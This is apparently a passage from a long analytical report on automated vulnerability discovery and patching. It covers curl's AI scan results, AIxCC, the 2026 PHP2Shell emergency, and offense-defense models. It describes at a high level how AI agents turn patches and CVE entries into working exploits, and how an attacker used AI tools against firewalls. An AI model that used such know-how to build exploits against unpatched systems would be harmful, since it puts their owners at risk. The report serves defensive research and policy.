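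One in five is far below the 94% on Anthropic's dashboard. The sample is tiny, and curl was an unusually hard target because other AI tools had already searched it. The difference also reflects who was judging. curl's maintainers knew what they had promised users, whereas an outside firm would have to work that out from the documentation.

Curl's maintainers were still open to outside scanning after the scan. In late October 2026, one of them, Max Dymond, asked Anthropic to include curl in a free scanning service for open-source projects. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first message about a finding arrived on 5 November.

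Some maintainers have responded quickly to reports from the AIxCC systems. FuzzingBrain found a memory error in simdutf, a text-conversion library that many other programs depend on, and the maintainers promptly released a fixed version. The maintainers of Apache Avro, which stores and transmits data, merged fixes for all three flaws the team reported. But by February 2026, the maintainers of BlueZ, the Bluetooth software for Linux, had released no fix for any of five reported flaws. The team found that it usually got the fastest response when it sent a short example of the flaw with a proposed patch.

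The reports have also raised the number of known flaws in curl. By early May 2026, the project had published 188 vulnerabilities in its entire history. Later that year, Stenberg (2026) counted 81 confirmed in 2026 alone. Only 14 of these were memory errors that a safer programming language would probably have prevented. Many of the other 67 were presumably logic errors, which need not crash a program. AIxCC required a crash as proof, so its results provide little evidence of how well the finalists would find or fix such flaws.

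Most of the vulnerabilities found in curl in recent years have been minor, and as of May 2026 the last high-severity one dated from October 2023. In autumn 2026, the maintainers received a report of a more serious one. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that they had then moved their next release forward by a few weeks, to 14 October 2026, and planned to fix 21 lesser vulnerabilities in the same version.

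## The race between exploitation and installed fixes

Curl's October release protected only the people who installed it, and neither contest measured how long installation takes. In the 2016 contest, a patch went live at most two rounds after a machine submitted it, or about 12 minutes at the day's average pace. The 45-minute average that DARPA announced for AIxCC patches covers only the time up to submission. Owners of real software usually take much longer to install a fix, and attackers can exploit the flaw until they do.

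### How fast attackers and owners move

Companies that investigate or track break-ins publish figures on how quickly attackers exploit flaws and owners install fixes, but they measure from different starting points. VulnCheck, which tracks attacks on known flaws, found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws during 2025, according to its *State of Exploitation 2026*. For about 29% of them, the evidence dated from the day the flaw entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities or earlier, up from about 24% in 2024. This measure depends on somebody noticing the attack. The catalogue entry may also appear before or after the patch, so the figure does not show how many owners could have updated in time.

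*How Low Can You Go?* (2024), a report by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, covers 138 flaws that attackers exploited in 2023. Attackers exploited 97 of these before a patch existed. They exploited 12% of the other 41 within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. These figures predate the current AI tools, so the delays are probably shorter now.

According to Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, organisations completely fixed only about 54% of the exploited flaws in their firewalls, remote-access gateways and other network-edge equipment over a year, and the median fix took 32 days. The data come largely from security scans, which miss any device that an organisation has forgotten it owns.

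Comparing these figures exaggerates the danger to owners who install fixes slowly. Mandiant measures the time until the first attack anywhere in the world, while most owners face an attack later or never. All three sets of figures also concern only flaws that attackers exploited, which are a small minority of the flaws that people find.

### What a patch reveals

Attackers can use a fix to find the flaw it repairs. Anyone who compared the two versions of the clinic's image server would see the new length check and could infer that an overlong name harms an unpatched server. The 2016 rules let rivals study each other's patches, but the machines made little use of them.

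Brumley, whose company later built Mayhem, had already helped to automate this kind of comparison. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues tested a system on five Microsoft programs and their updates. The system found checks that an update had added, then used a solver to calculate an input that would fail the new check and was therefore a good candidate for attacking the old version. It produced working attacks on all five programs, typically within minutes. However, it was designed for patches that add input checks, and some of the attacks could only disable the target.

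The result mattered because Microsoft distributed each update over many hours, so an attacker who received it early could attack computers that were still waiting for it. As one remedy, Brumley and colleagues proposed sending out encrypted patches and then releasing the key to everyone at once.

Language models can also help attackers turn the public description of a flaw into an exploit. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, gave a group of AI agents the catalogue entries for 841 recent flaws, along with linked material such as patches. The agents rebuilt the vulnerable software and produced a working exploit for 428 of the flaws (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. In *Can AI weaponize new CVEs in under 15 minutes?* (2025), Weiss and Khayet reported that their system produced exploits in 10 to 15 minutes for about a dollar each.

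These researchers attacked test copies they had set up themselves. An exploit that works there may fail on a busy server with different settings and extra defences. An emergency in October 2026 showed how large that difference can be.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is an open-source programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. Its developers released emergency fixes for two related flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker without an account run code on a server.

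| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The security company Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the main flaw |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server receives the first known attack |
| 18 October | PHP's developers finish the fix |
| 20 October | Details leak |
| 21 October | PHP publishes the fixes |
| 23–24 October | An attacker breaks into about two dozen firewalls |
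| 29 October | Deadline for US federal agencies to install the fixes |
| 19 November | PHP patches seven more critical flaws |

The developers had known about the underlying problem since 2024, when one of them noticed it while fixing something else, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody knew a way to exploit it, and every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking third-party PHP extensions. The security team could not agree on one, so the work stalled for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

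In 2026, researchers using AI tools showed that attackers could exploit the problem. Calif did so 12 days into its audit, which was part of an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day, and the security company Wiz reported another line of attack within two weeks. Because several teams found the flaw almost at once, attackers with similar tools might find it too. The timing is weaker evidence for this than fully independent discoveries would be, because Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme and both had a reason to examine PHP that summer.

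The public fix came 71 days after Calif's report, nearly six times as long as Calif took to find the flaw. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, writes that the fix changed 390 files because code throughout PHP relied on the old way of handling memory shortages. The longest time limit in AIxCC was 12 hours, and most of its planted flaws needed only a small local change. Its results therefore provide little evidence of how quickly AI systems could repair a flaw this deep in a program's design.

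Preparing the release took up part of the 71 days. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a plan to get fixes to the biggest web hosts before the public announcement, similar to the 2008 proposal to distribute patches first and reveal their contents later. The plan held until 20 October, when screenshots about the flaws spread online and the security company watchTowr publicly confirmed that they were real. PHP then brought its release forward by a day.

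Chainguard, which supplies software packages, shipped its fixes before the agreed time. Its chief executive justified this by citing reports of attacks. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports did not hold up and that the decision was wrong. Both sides had a reasonable concern, since an early fix protects the company's own customers but also lets attackers study it while everyone else waits.

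The leak also spread poor advice. Daubois notes that the most commonly recommended temporary setting protected against only one of the two flaws. An owner who changed that setting but postponed the update would have remained exposed to the other flaw.

### Millions of attempts and few break-ins

Attackers started before the fixes came out. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's security team, which found an attempt from 17 October against one of its honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks. Nobody knows how the attacker learned of the flaw. Amazon found several more exploits from about 02:00 UTC on 21 October, 12 hours before the official release, but could not tell whether any would have worked on a real system.

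Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the count had reached millions by the next day. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen a single attempt succeed, so the counts measure only attackers' interest.

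Many owners, including Japanese banks and airlines, accepted downtime to keep their services safe. The British government lost 32 services, mostly because it took them down as a precaution, according to *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026). The 2016 rules had also made the machines accept downtime to install a patch, although none of these owners knew how likely an attack was to succeed.

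By 26 October, nobody had reported mass exploitation. A Delft laboratory had counted more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful takeovers of his honeypots, but he had configured them to be easy targets. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, withdrew a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency.

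More serious evidence appeared three days later. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that the monitoring company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations. Another company, Dream, had recovered an attacker's tools and logs, which recorded break-ins at 24 firewalls (Dream's own headline gives 25 servers). The attacker had started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240 that matched the exploit and were in the United States, Japan, Taiwan or South Korea, and broken into about one in ten of these.

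Dream attributes the campaign to a Chinese attacker and found traces of several AI tools, including Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi. It is unclear how much of the exploit these tools wrote. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, declined to comment on the findings, so they rest mainly on the company's own reading of the logs.

Most of these attacks came two or three days after the fixes were released. CISA added the flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities the following week and gave federal agencies until 29 October to patch. An agency could have met this deadline and still have updated five days too late. The catalogue is useful for deciding which flaws to fix first, but CISA adds a flaw only after it has evidence of exploitation, so the deadlines fall after the first attacks.

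The fixes were also incomplete. On 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). A related flaw had become public two days after the October release. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP scheduled a fix for this flaw in the November update, so owners who had installed every available patch were still exposed for 27 days.

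### Why the mass attack did not come

Whittaker attributes the attackers' limited success to the early delivery of fixes to large hosts, which must have reduced the number of targets. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because attackers also mostly failed against the many servers that remained unpatched. The difficulty of exploitation probably mattered more. Steve Bagley explains, in a video that Tsai summarises, that the attack depends on a predictable arrangement inside the server, and on a busy site other visitors' requests keep disturbing that arrangement.

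Constantin quotes a researcher at the startup Tolmo whose team built an exploit in under a day despite the difficulty. Trail of Bits, the runner-up in AIxCC, built one that works on ordinary server configurations under load, according to its chief executive, and has not released it. Around 26 October, Sanabria, a security analyst, judged that none of the publicly available exploits worked. By then, attackers and researchers had had nearly a week to use AI models on the problem, so the laboratory's 51% success rate and 15-minute exploits are a poor guide to flaws of this kind.

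The alarm may have helped by persuading owners to update quickly. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted. The small number of known break-ins does not settle this, because intruders who only install a backdoor may go unnoticed for months.

The number of servers still at risk is hard to determine. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* relies on the version number each server reports, but Linux distributors often add a fix to an old version without changing its number. For example, a fully patched Ubuntu server still reports PHP 8.3.6, well below the official fixed version, 8.3.36 (sonic0002, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). A server that appears safe may also be vulnerable. Versions 8.1 and older will get no official fix, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, notes that many servers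 run outdated versions.

### Equipment that owners cannot easily patch

The firewalls in Dream's report had PHP built in. The owner of such a device generally cannot replace PHP and has to wait for the manufacturer's update. Sanabria lists old home routers, storage devices and office appliances among the other products that contain PHP. He considers them low risk as long as untrusted networks cannot reach them. That is reasonable for a storage device, but it does not help with a firewall, which has to be connected to the internet.

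After the 2016 final, Brookings' *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today’s cybersecurity risks* argued that the contest was less useful to defenders than to attackers, because the obstacles to patching are seldom technological. Software companies can be slow to issue fixes and rarely let customers change the code. Security staff often must wait for a weekly or monthly slot when the business allows changes. Some networks contain a server so fragile that staff are not even allowed to scan it, because an interruption could cost millions.

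AIxCC partly answers the first objection, since anyone may repair open-source code. But the clinic would still need someone to build and support its private version and merge its change with every later release. The other two objections apply equally to machine-written patches, and even a perfect one that arrives in 45 minutes has to wait for the monthly slot.

Industrial equipment and connected devices are even harder to patch, and Brookings mentions networks that run code from the 1990s or earlier. A factory may be able to stop a production line for an update only during planned maintenance. In hospitals, a device may be in use on a patient, and the manufacturer may have to test each change for safety. ARPA-H, DARPA's partner in AIxCC, has put the average time to patch a flaw in health care at 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 days in other industries. This average covers very different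 equipment, from office computers to scanners, so the time for any one device may be much shorter or longer.

Such delays mean that flaw-finding systems can harm these owners as well as help them. If a system finds a flaw in old medical equipment and the report becomes public, attackers learn about it long before most hospitals can act. The owner's best option may be to block access to the device from other networks, although Brookings warns that this can be cumbersome and may not work.

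### Removing the wait

Automatic updates, which modern browsers and phones already use, avoid some of the delay because they don't wait for the owner to decide. But a faulty update spreads just as quickly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Publishers therefore often release an update to a small group first. This gives attackers a chance to study the update and attack computers that don't have it yet, as Brumley and colleagues warned in 2008.

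Hosted services, where a provider runs the software for its customers, can remove the wait. DreamHost, a web-hosting company, applied the PHP fixes across its entire network, so its customers did not have to install them. Dowling describes a similar case from the same week. GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, had contained a critical flaw since 2014. The company had already patched its hosted versions when the news came out, but everyone who ran their own copy still had to update.

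Hosting makes owners dependent on one provider. Dowling also reports that a power failure in a single London zone of Google's cloud took down 38 of its services and disrupted Lloyds, HSBC and Royal Mail. Hosting is probably still a good choice for the clinic, which has no security staff, but it isn't an option for a hospital with a 20-year-old scanner.

General hardening is meant to limit the harm from flaws that nobody has found yet. PHP2Shell gives some evidence that it works. On the firewalls, PHP ran with limited permissions, so the PHP flaw let the attacker run commands but not take full control. The attacker needed a second flaw, in Linux, to get further. The PHP fix also includes hardening. PHP now stops the process if a request goes too far over its memory limit, much as Mechanical Phish's protective code turned takeovers into crashes in 2016.

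But hardening mostly makes attacks harder rather than impossible. Trail of Bits says its exploit works even when the server randomizes its memory layout, a standard defence, and Dream's attacker did find the second flaw. Hardening is most valuable to owners who cannot patch quickly, but the old equipment that most needs it is usually less hardened than newer equipment.

### Break-ins that use no software flaw

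Many break-ins would still happen if software were patched faster. In Verizon's 2025 report, which covers the year to October 2024, attackers got in with stolen or guessed passwords in 22% of breaches and through a software flaw in 20%. Another 16% began with phishing, messages that trick people into giving up a password or running a malicious program. These shares depend on which victims report to Verizon and its partners, and investigators cannot always tell how an intruder got in.

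The contests for cyber reasoning systems excluded such attacks by design. The 2016 machines had no employees to deceive or passwords to steal, and AIxCC counted only faults in code. In the looser trials of AI agents, however, some attackers got in with exposed or default passwords, and no patch would have stopped them.

Attackers can also use software flaws to steal passwords, and stolen passwords to reach software flaws. Dream's attacker used the firewall break-ins to collect account passwords and private keys from a network affiliated with the US government, and left hidden programs on most of the other firewalls for later access. An owner who installed the PHP fix the next day would have closed the original hole, but the attacker could still have returned through the hidden program or with the stolen passwords.

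## Models of whether automation helps attackers or defenders

Each of these results comes from a particular contest, project or attack, so working out what better tools would do elsewhere takes a model. *How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017), written partly by people behind Mechanical Phish and Mayhem, presents the model closest to the 2016 final. It uses game theory to calculate what a player should do with a newly discovered flaw.

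### Attack, patch or keep quiet

In this model, two players, such as two countries, run the same flawed software. In each round, a player that knows of the flaw can attack, release a patch or keep the flaw secret for later. A player that does not know of it can only wait. It may find the flaw through its own search or learn of it from its rival, either by capturing the exploit used in an attack or by analyzing a patch.

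Five quantities describe each player:

- its chance of finding the flaw in a given round
- its chance of capturing and reusing a rival's exploit
- how fast it installs a patch on its own computers
- how many rounds it needs to turn a patch into an exploit
- how much it gains from an attack

One player's gain is the other's loss. A program works backwards from the last round to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

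Once a player releases a patch, its rival should attack as soon as it has an exploit and continue until every machine is patched, because attacking no longer reveals anything new to the other player. This holds for any parameter values. AI models can shorten the time it takes to develop an exploit. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download, on Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

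Other results depend on the values chosen for the model. In one example, country A finds flaws easily but has much more to lose, since B gains ten times as much from an attack as A does. B also has a 90% chance of capturing and reusing any exploit A launches. Under these conditions, both countries do best to patch immediately and never attack. When Bao and colleagues removed the ability to reuse exploits, both countries attacked until the end of the game. When they instead made B slower to install patches, A attacked. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, an earlier paper by Moore and colleagues, implied that at least one player should always attack, but its game ended after a single choice, so neither player risked retaliation.

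That fear restrains only attackers who have something to protect. A criminal group that runs little software of its own has less reason to hold back, so the peaceful result probably applies better to countries than to extortion gangs.

Bao and colleagues also replayed the 2016 final, using their model to choose Mechanical Phish's actions. They estimated the rivals' abilities from the first 15 rounds, and the points lost to each patch from its first round in use. Mechanical Phish's score rose from 254,452 to 268,543, enough for second place. In a separate test on 11 services in the last rounds, using the model raised the score on five and lowered it on none, in some cases by withdrawing a patch that had lost too many points.

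The replay offers only modest support for the game theory. Team Shellphish's own recalculations had reached similar scores with much simpler rules, although the team chose those rules with hindsight. Bao and colleagues kept the rivals' actions fixed and considered only the current round, because the contest was not zero-sum. The replay therefore left the model's main novelty, planning several rounds ahead, largely untested.

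### More searching on both sides

Automation should let attackers and defenders alike find more flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked who gains when both search harder. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, the defender independently finds *D*, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The defender has missed a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of the flaws, so the attacker can expect to hold this many usable ones:

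*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

If the clinic's image server has 100 flaws and each side finds 10 at random, the attacker has, on average, nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25, and if each finds 90, the attacker has nine. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because two small random samples seldom overlap much, but later it helps the defender, who has few flaws left to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where the defending army leaves gaps in a border until both armies are large enough for it to close them.

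The formula assumes that the attacker can't use any flaw the defender finds. In practice, some patches are wrong, and many owners install good ones late or never. If both sides find *x* flaws, and only a share *f* of those the defender finds get a working, installed fix, the attacker has *x*(1 − *fx*/*N*) usable flaws.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if all finds are fixed | If 80% are fixed | If 50% are fixed |
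|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 25 | 18.8 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 37.5 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 30.0 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |

If defenders fix half or fewer of the vulnerabilities they find, the turning point never comes, and better tools on both sides always leave the attacker with more unpatched vulnerabilities. The AIxCC finalists' fix rate of 80% is above that level, but the 12% on Anthropic's dashboard is still far below it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises the related objection that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters only if companies invest in defence.

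If the attacker needs only one usable flaw, counting usable flaws also makes the defender's position look better than it is. Suppose both sides find 99 of the 100 flaws and the defender fixes all 99 it found. The attacker still has a usable flaw unless both sides missed the same one, so it succeeds 99% of the time. Measured by the attacker's chance of success, the defender gains almost nothing until its search is nearly complete.

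### How often two searchers find the same flaw

These figures apply when the two sides search independently. If they tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. The next table covers an attacker who has found 20 flaws, with different probabilities that the defender has found and fixed each one.

| Chance that the defender has fixed a given flaw | Usable flaws left, out of 20 | Chance that at least one is left |
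|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 18.9 | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 16 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 10 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 2 | 88% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

The 20% row assumes that each side finds 20 of 100 flaws at random. The 5.7% comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart. They examined a private collection of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about that share of the underlying flaws in a year. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the study the most sophisticated analysis of rediscovery to date, though not conclusive. Its estimate supports an older argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that attackers have seldom found the flaws that defenders fix, so fixing them barely reduces the supply of flaws available to attackers.

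The RAND figure dates from before language models, when people searched in their own ways. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may be more likely to find the same flaws as each other, which would favour the defender. The nearly simultaneous reports of the PHP2Shell flaw are some evidence of this overlap.

The AIxCC flaws allow a rough test of how often separate automated searches find the same flaws. Plain fuzzing triggered 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and the finalists together found 32 of those 34. If the two searches had been independent, the finalists would have found about 29, so an attacker with only a fuzzer would have had five flaws the finalists had missed instead of two. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, and some overlap was inevitable because the finalists also used fuzzers. Still, the 94% rediscovery rate is so far above RAND's 5.7% that it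 would be a mistake to apply RAND's figure to automated searches of the same code.

### Whether flaws run out

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula also applies only if the number of flaws is limited. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that finding flaws made software noticeably better. The data could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years.

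In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter examined seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security. They found that 62% of the vulnerabilities reported in that period were already present when it began. The system became more secure with age, but slowly. In an earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment had predicted a faster decline in vulnerabilities. The larger data set in *Milk or Wine* also showed the decline starting later.

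Studies of longer periods reached similar conclusions. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues examined 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox and found that both became less vulnerable. They add that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Dana quotes a study of open-source projects that found no evidence that developers were introducing significantly fewer flaws over time. Old code may therefore become more secure while new code introduces new flaws.

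All these studies count reported flaws, and the counts depend on how many people are working on the flaws. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the number of people fixing vulnerabilities rose and fell with the number of fixes. A year with few reports may therefore mean that the flaws are running out or that fewer people are looking for them.

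A better tool can also find many more vulnerabilities in software that seemed to have few left. People had searched curl for decades, yet its maintainers confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expects the current surge in discoveries across the internet to take a long time to level off. Until it does, defenders are likely to be in the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where more searching helps attackers.

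### Scanning before release and the one missed flaw

DARPA, under Walker and then Carney, based both contests on the idea that machines could help defenders by finding and fixing flaws faster and more cheaply than people. The best argument that automation favors defenders is that they see the code first. A developer can run every available tool on a change before release, and users never have to patch a flaw removed at that stage. If tools let defenders find most of the flaws in their systems faster than developers add new ones, Garfinkel and Dafoe write, "the picture would seem to decisively favor defense". AIxCC's delta scans and curl's automatic reviews suggest that language models are well suited to checking changes. But checking changes before release doesn't fix flaws in a firewall or scanner that is already in use.

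Defenders also control the systems that attackers have to cross. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, argues in *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that the ability to "impose delays and frictions" could let defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, but that this advantage is "far from guaranteed".

By contrast, Healey (2021) writes in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* that attackers "in cyberspace have had the systemwide advantage for decades," and thinks that only innovations that work across the whole internet could reverse it. Automation adds to this advantage if it lets attackers try every target with little effort, since they need only one missed flaw to get in.

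Getting in is often only the first step of an attack. In the PHP2Shell attacks on firewalls, the intruder needed a second flaw to take full control. Suppose an intruder has to get past ten layers of defence and has an even chance of passing each one undetected. About one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. If faster tools raised the chance at each layer to 60%, about one in 165 would succeed, and the defender would need about four more layers to restore the original odds.

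*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models this race between intrusion and detection in more detail. In its model, defenders who lose speed relative to attackers can compensate with only a linear increase in the number of defences, while a small change in relative speed has as much effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks. It is hard to predict which side AI will speed up more. Defenders can add delays, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions, and attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

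The morning after the final, Dave Aitel, who later criticised the replayed attacks in the 2016 data, doubted that the machines would change much for either attackers or defenders. All the teams had used much the same methods, mainly fuzzing, and only two had solved some of the medium-difficulty challenges. Aitel took this as the limit of what the techniques could handle. He added that a real breakthrough would have restricted the field to the few countries that could afford supercomputers, whereas about 90% of this technology was already available as open source.

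Aitel was right that fuzzing and symbolic execution would not be enough, since language models accounted for most of the extra flaws the AIxCC finalists found. But the predicted ceiling has not held for automation in general. The point about open source has held up better, because all seven AIxCC systems are public and attackers can run their flaw-finding parts too.

Other analysts reject a single answer. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that "balance" can refer to spending, damage or difficulty, and argues that it is more useful to ask what would help defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defensive AI may also speed up attacks, so the balance could shift unpredictably. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* adds that automating one skill may not lead to many more successful attacks, because fear of retaliation,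 rather than lack of skill, holds some attackers back.

These views are compatible with the models. The argument that automation helps defenders is strongest for new code that a developer checks before release, while the argument that it helps attackers is strongest for old equipment that nobody updates. In other cases, much depends on which side gets the better tools first.

### A lead of six or seven months

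The strongest AI models are closed, so people can use them only through the developer, which can monitor users and block them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it in private. Barry estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026). GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in the comparison, scored 160 on Epoch's index. Closed models released in March and April had scored between 157 and 165, and the best closed model had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores are based on only a few tests.

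The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in its own tests. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The simulated networks in these tests had no active defenders, so the scores measure skill at attack, not the chance of breaking into a well-guarded company. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had stayed about the same while the open models had become more capable.

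AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar ones. A half-year lag would have covered the 71 days PHP took to publish its fix, but not the 491 days that ARPA-H gives as the average patching time in health care. Defenders also lose their lead if attackers can use closed models, and the attacker in Dream's logs had left traces of Claude Code. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes that nobody can now restrict powerful attacking tools to well-meaning users.

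*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that the owners of the best models might be able to protect everyone else from weaker ones, but not in fields that inherently favour attack. The owners also lose their advantage once models approach the limit of what is possible in a field, because weaker models then catch up.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula roughly estimates how capable a hostile AI would have to be. The table shows how many of 100 flaws the AI must find to expect one that the defender has not fixed. The middle column assumes that the two sides search independently, and the last assumes that both find flaws in the same order, from easiest to hardest.

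| Flaws the defender has fixed | Finds needed, independent search | Finds needed, same order |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 51 |
| 80 | 5 | 81 |
| 90 | 10 | 91 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |

If a defender has fixed 90 flaws, a hostile AI that searches independently could be far weaker than the defender's AI and still expect to get in. If both search in the same order, the hostile AI has to be better. The overlap in the flaws found in AIxCC suggests that comparable tools may search in a similar order, but those flaws were planted, and an attacker could deliberately search in unusual places. If an owner has not installed a published fix, the hostile AI doesn't need to find a flaw and only has to turn the patch into an exploit, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.
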